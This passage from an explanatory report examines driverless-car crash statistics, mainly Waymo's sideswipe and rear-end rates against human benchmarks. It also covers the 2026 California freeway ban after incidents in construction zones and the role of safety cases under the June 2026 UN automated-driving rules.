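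Two features of the injury figures favour Waymo. The company raised the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the 68 lateral crashes would drop to about 46, and the reduction would be 74%. Driverless taxis also travel empty much of the time, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. The airbag figures avoid both problems, since they include no correction and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction there is similar, although three crashes are too few to measure it precisely.

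The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A crash between a Waymo and another car adds one vehicle to Waymo's count, while a crash between two human drivers adds two to theirs. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the first number would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is. The earlier mileage calculations used a rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles, whereas Waymo's benchmarks count vehicles.

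#### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, reached a similar result by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. They applied this standard because companies had to report even a scratch, while human drivers often don't report serious damage.

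Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period and had nine reportable sideswipes, or 0.18 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 0.77, so Waymo's was 77% lower, with a 95% range of 55% to 88%. Three of the nine sideswipes involved vehicles going the opposite way, which leaves six that could have come from a merge or lane change.

The count of reportable sideswipes also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Of 134 same-direction sideswipes across all companies, Teoh and colleagues classed two as reportable, 13 as possibly reportable and 119 as too minor. They counted the possibly reportable cases against the companies, which makes the comparison stricter.

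Crash rates based on only a few crashes can mislead in either direction. Waymo's overall rate of reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate, but its Austin rate, based on two crashes, was 3% above. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Even this kind of comparison is impossible for the other companies because their mileage is missing. Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in October 2023, had two reportable same-direction sideswipes in driverless operation. Nobody can tell whether that is good or bad without knowing how far its cars drove.

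### Who moved into whom

The lateral crash figures don't show how well a car chooses gaps. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault, whether its car changed lanes or another driver cut in. The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a system could beat the human average and still misjudge tight gaps.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses federal reports from every operator to compare driverless crashes with human ones. In same-direction sideswipes, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. The other vehicle must therefore have been moving into the driverless car in about two-thirds of these crashes.

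The standard merging and cut-in tests have no exact equivalent. The closest is the verdict for a car that stops partway through a merge and blocks the arriving vehicle. A car waiting in a queue at a red light is also stationary, but it has done nothing wrong. The 65% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't prove that the driverless cars were blameless. In the other 35%, the driverless car was moving, as it would be in a lane change or a cut-in.

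The written descriptions aren't a reliable way to tell which vehicle struck the other, because the operators write them. Jang had a large language model identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that it was the automated car, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. Contact points and recordings are a better starting point for investigating a lane-change crash, with the operator's account as a supplement.

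#### Merges that end in a rear-end crash

A merge can also end in a front-to-rear crash if the gap behind or ahead is too short. For crashes between two vehicles, Teoh and colleagues counted the cars that were hit from behind separately from those that hit the vehicle ahead:

| Front-to-rear crashes | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% range) |
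|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Another vehicle ran into the car | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |

Waymo's cars are clearly better than human drivers at not hitting the vehicle ahead. Jang's results suggest the same of driverless cars in general. In the more serious rear-end crashes, these cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

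The evidence of improvement is much weaker for crashes in which the driverless car is hit from behind, the kind that merging into short rear gaps would cause. The range in the table includes no improvement. Many of these crashes probably had nothing to do with merging, since drivers also run into cars that have stopped at junctions. In Jang's data, 52% of the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary. Some of the others may have just changed lanes. The federal form has a field for each vehicle's movement before the crash, so researchers could count the rear-end crashes that began with a lane change and compare that number with the figure for human drivers.

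#### How a definition can reverse the result

Jang also compared the mix of crash types among serious crashes. When a crash counted as serious if any vehicle was towed, same-direction sideswipes were 2.2 times as common among driverless crashes as among human ones. When the other vehicle had to be towed for a crash to count, they were 0.34 times as common.

The reversal comes from how fleets handle minor damage. A scraped sensor can leave a driverless car unable to drive itself, so the operator tows it. A human driver whose car had the same scrape would drive home. The federal files contain 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. A reader who saw only the first comparison might conclude that driverless cars have a particular problem with lane changes.

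These are shares of crashes rather than rates. If a fleet eliminated most of its intersection crashes and kept the same number of sideswipes, the sideswipe share would rise even though the cars had become safer.

A fall in reported sideswipes after June 2025 wouldn't show that the cars had improved at changing lanes. That month, NHTSA raised the minimum damage at which companies have to report a crash, bringing it closer to the threshold for a police report. About nine in ten of the earlier same-direction sideswipes were too minor for a police report, so many crashes of this kind may no longer appear in the files.

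### Freeways and the November 2026 restrictions

None of these crash rates covers freeways. Waymo's cars didn't drive there without a human driver during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and the company's own update excludes freeways because it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Human drivers in the same areas had 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways.

The city results are also mostly from slow roads. Of Waymo's 64 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS study, 31 were on roads with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, and none were on roads with a limit above 45 mph (72 km/h). Merging into slower traffic requires a much shorter gap. In the 2024 lane-change calculation, a car traveling at 36 km/h needs a rear gap of 89.5 m when traffic is moving at 80 km/h, but only about 36 m when traffic is moving at 40 km/h. A low crash rate on city streets is therefore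 weak evidence that a car can join a freeway safely.

By November 2026, Waymo was offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

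On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes repeated drives into work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, its second freeway pause of the year. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo, the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo's cars continued to operate on city streets.

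#### How a good average can hide an untested situation

An 82% reduction in injury crashes is compatible with an official finding of imminent hazard. The most direct reason is that the 82% figure covers only city streets, so it excludes anything that happened on Route 101.

Even if Waymo's crash data included freeways, a rare fault would hardly affect the average. If a car met a particular kind of roadworks once every million miles and had an injury crash there one time in ten, this would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The reduction relative to human drivers would fall only from 82% to 80%, even though a one-in-ten chance of an injury crash at those roadworks would be unacceptable.

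A crash rate also leaves out dangerous events that end well. Three cars drove into a closure and nobody was hurt, so they added nothing to the count. As with repeated test runs, three harmless outcomes are too few to rule out a high failure rate. Because the cars run the same software, a fault can send one after another into the same work zone, whereas a human driver may correctly read a row of cones that the previous driver misread.

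The closure also shows a limitation of merging tests, which treat more room as safer. A closed lane may be empty for hundreds of metres in both directions, so it would count as one of the easiest to enter in a test that checked only gaps. A police traffic break creates the same problem because it leaves a long stretch of empty road ahead of the patrol cars. In both situations, the car needs to recognise that it is not allowed to use the space.

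Li and colleagues excluded temporary construction sites from their basic cases, so perfect results in those cases wouldn't have ruled this fault out. A tester could easily add a closed lane to the catalogue now, but it was hard to recognise beforehand that it needed a test.

California's restriction is a reasonable response to this evidence. It stopped the cars from using the roads where they had repeatedly gone wrong and where there was no crash rate to weigh against those incidents, but let them keep driving on the streets where their record is good.

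Measuring freeway safety could take a long time. If human drivers had lateral injury crashes at the same rate on freeways as on city streets, Waymo would need to drive about 12 million freeway miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse than theirs. The actual human rate on freeways may differ, which would change that distance.

### Whether test results predict crash rates

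No published study appears to check whether a system's results in merging or lane-change tests predict its later crash rate. Nobody can work it out from existing papers either, because the available test results and crash rates aren't for the same versions of the same systems. The eight systems that Li and colleagues tested have detailed merging results, but no crash rates on public roads for the versions tested. Waymo has a crash rate, but it wasn't one of the eight.

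The closest evidence comes from Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its researchers reconstructed crashes between human drivers and put the Waymo system in place of one of them. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo's later record on the road was also good. (That this 82% matches the reduction in injury crashes is a coincidence.)

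This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that better test results lead to fewer crashes. The simulations covered fatal crashes, and Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for its fatal crash rate to be compared with the human rate. A system could also do well in the first role because it obeys the speed limit and can't be drunk, even if it judges gaps poorly. The evidence also comes from only one company, so there is no lower-scoring system to compare it with.

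Lane-change crashes are too rare for a useful comparison between versions of one company's software. If Waymo's 12 lateral injury crashes were divided equally among four versions, each would have three. A count of three is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so one version could be several times as dangerous as another even if their counts were the same. Waymo combines its software versions for this reason.

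Selection can also make a good test look uninformative, because a company normally releases only the versions that pass its own tests. Suppose a test is good at separating dangerous versions from safe ones, and the company never releases the dangerous ones. The released versions would then have similar scores and similar crash rates, and a study of them might find no relationship between scores and crash rates.

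A more practical study would use events that happen more often than crashes. For example, researchers could measure how often the vehicle behind has to brake harder than 3 m/s² (the normal limit in UN Regulation 157) after the automated car changes lanes. They could then check whether versions that accepted short rear gaps in simulation caused more of this braking on the road. That would test the prediction directly, though researchers would still need to show that hard braking is correlated with crashes.

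### Safety cases and the 2026 UN rules

No test score reliably predicts crashes, so regulators need other evidence too. One way to combine it is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo's safety case explains the system, the methods and measures used to check it, and the results. The company uses it to support the claim that a version is safe enough to release, then uses the crash comparison as a check afterwards.

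For lane changes, a safety case might claim that the car never forces a vehicle behind it to brake dangerously. The developer could support this claim with simulated merges at many gaps, track tests of the brakes and sensors, and records of how other vehicles responded on real roads. The developer would also have to justify its assumptions, such as the highest speed at which another vehicle would approach. If the car later met faster traffic, a reviewer could see which part of the argument no longer held.

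The UN rules on automated driving adopted on 24 June 2026 take a similar approach. They rely less on fixed pass marks, such as the cut-in formula in Regulation 157, and more on three other things:

- **A safety case**, in which the manufacturer argues that the system is safe and provides the evidence.
- **Safety management**, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks while it develops the system and after it goes on sale.
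- **In-service reporting**, so that authorities learn about problems that appear once the cars are on the road.

A merging test can support a specific claim in the safety case, and a collision in a valid test can disprove that claim. But passing a set of tests isn't enough for approval if the rest of the safety case is weak.

Relying on safety cases makes the rules more flexible, since the manufacturer of a motorway system and the operator of a city taxi can provide different evidence. It also gives assessors more responsibility. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case, whereas a fixed formula treats every manufacturer alike. A safety case can still overlook a hazard. Waymo already had a safety case when its cars drove into the closure on Route 101.

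In-service reporting is meant to catch what the earlier stages miss, but US experience shows that crash reports alone are not enough. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the current US data system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. They also want standard crash types and a clear record of who or what was driving just before impact. For merging, reports of self-driving cars wrongly entering lanes and of other drivers braking hard would also be useful, because they can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

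The rules take effect in different ways because countries belong to different UN vehicle agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which covers Europe and Japan among others, members have six months to object to a new regulation before it enters into force, so one adopted in late June 2026 can't enter into force before the end of December. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, a global technical regulation applies in a country only after that country adopts it into its own law, so there is no common starting date.
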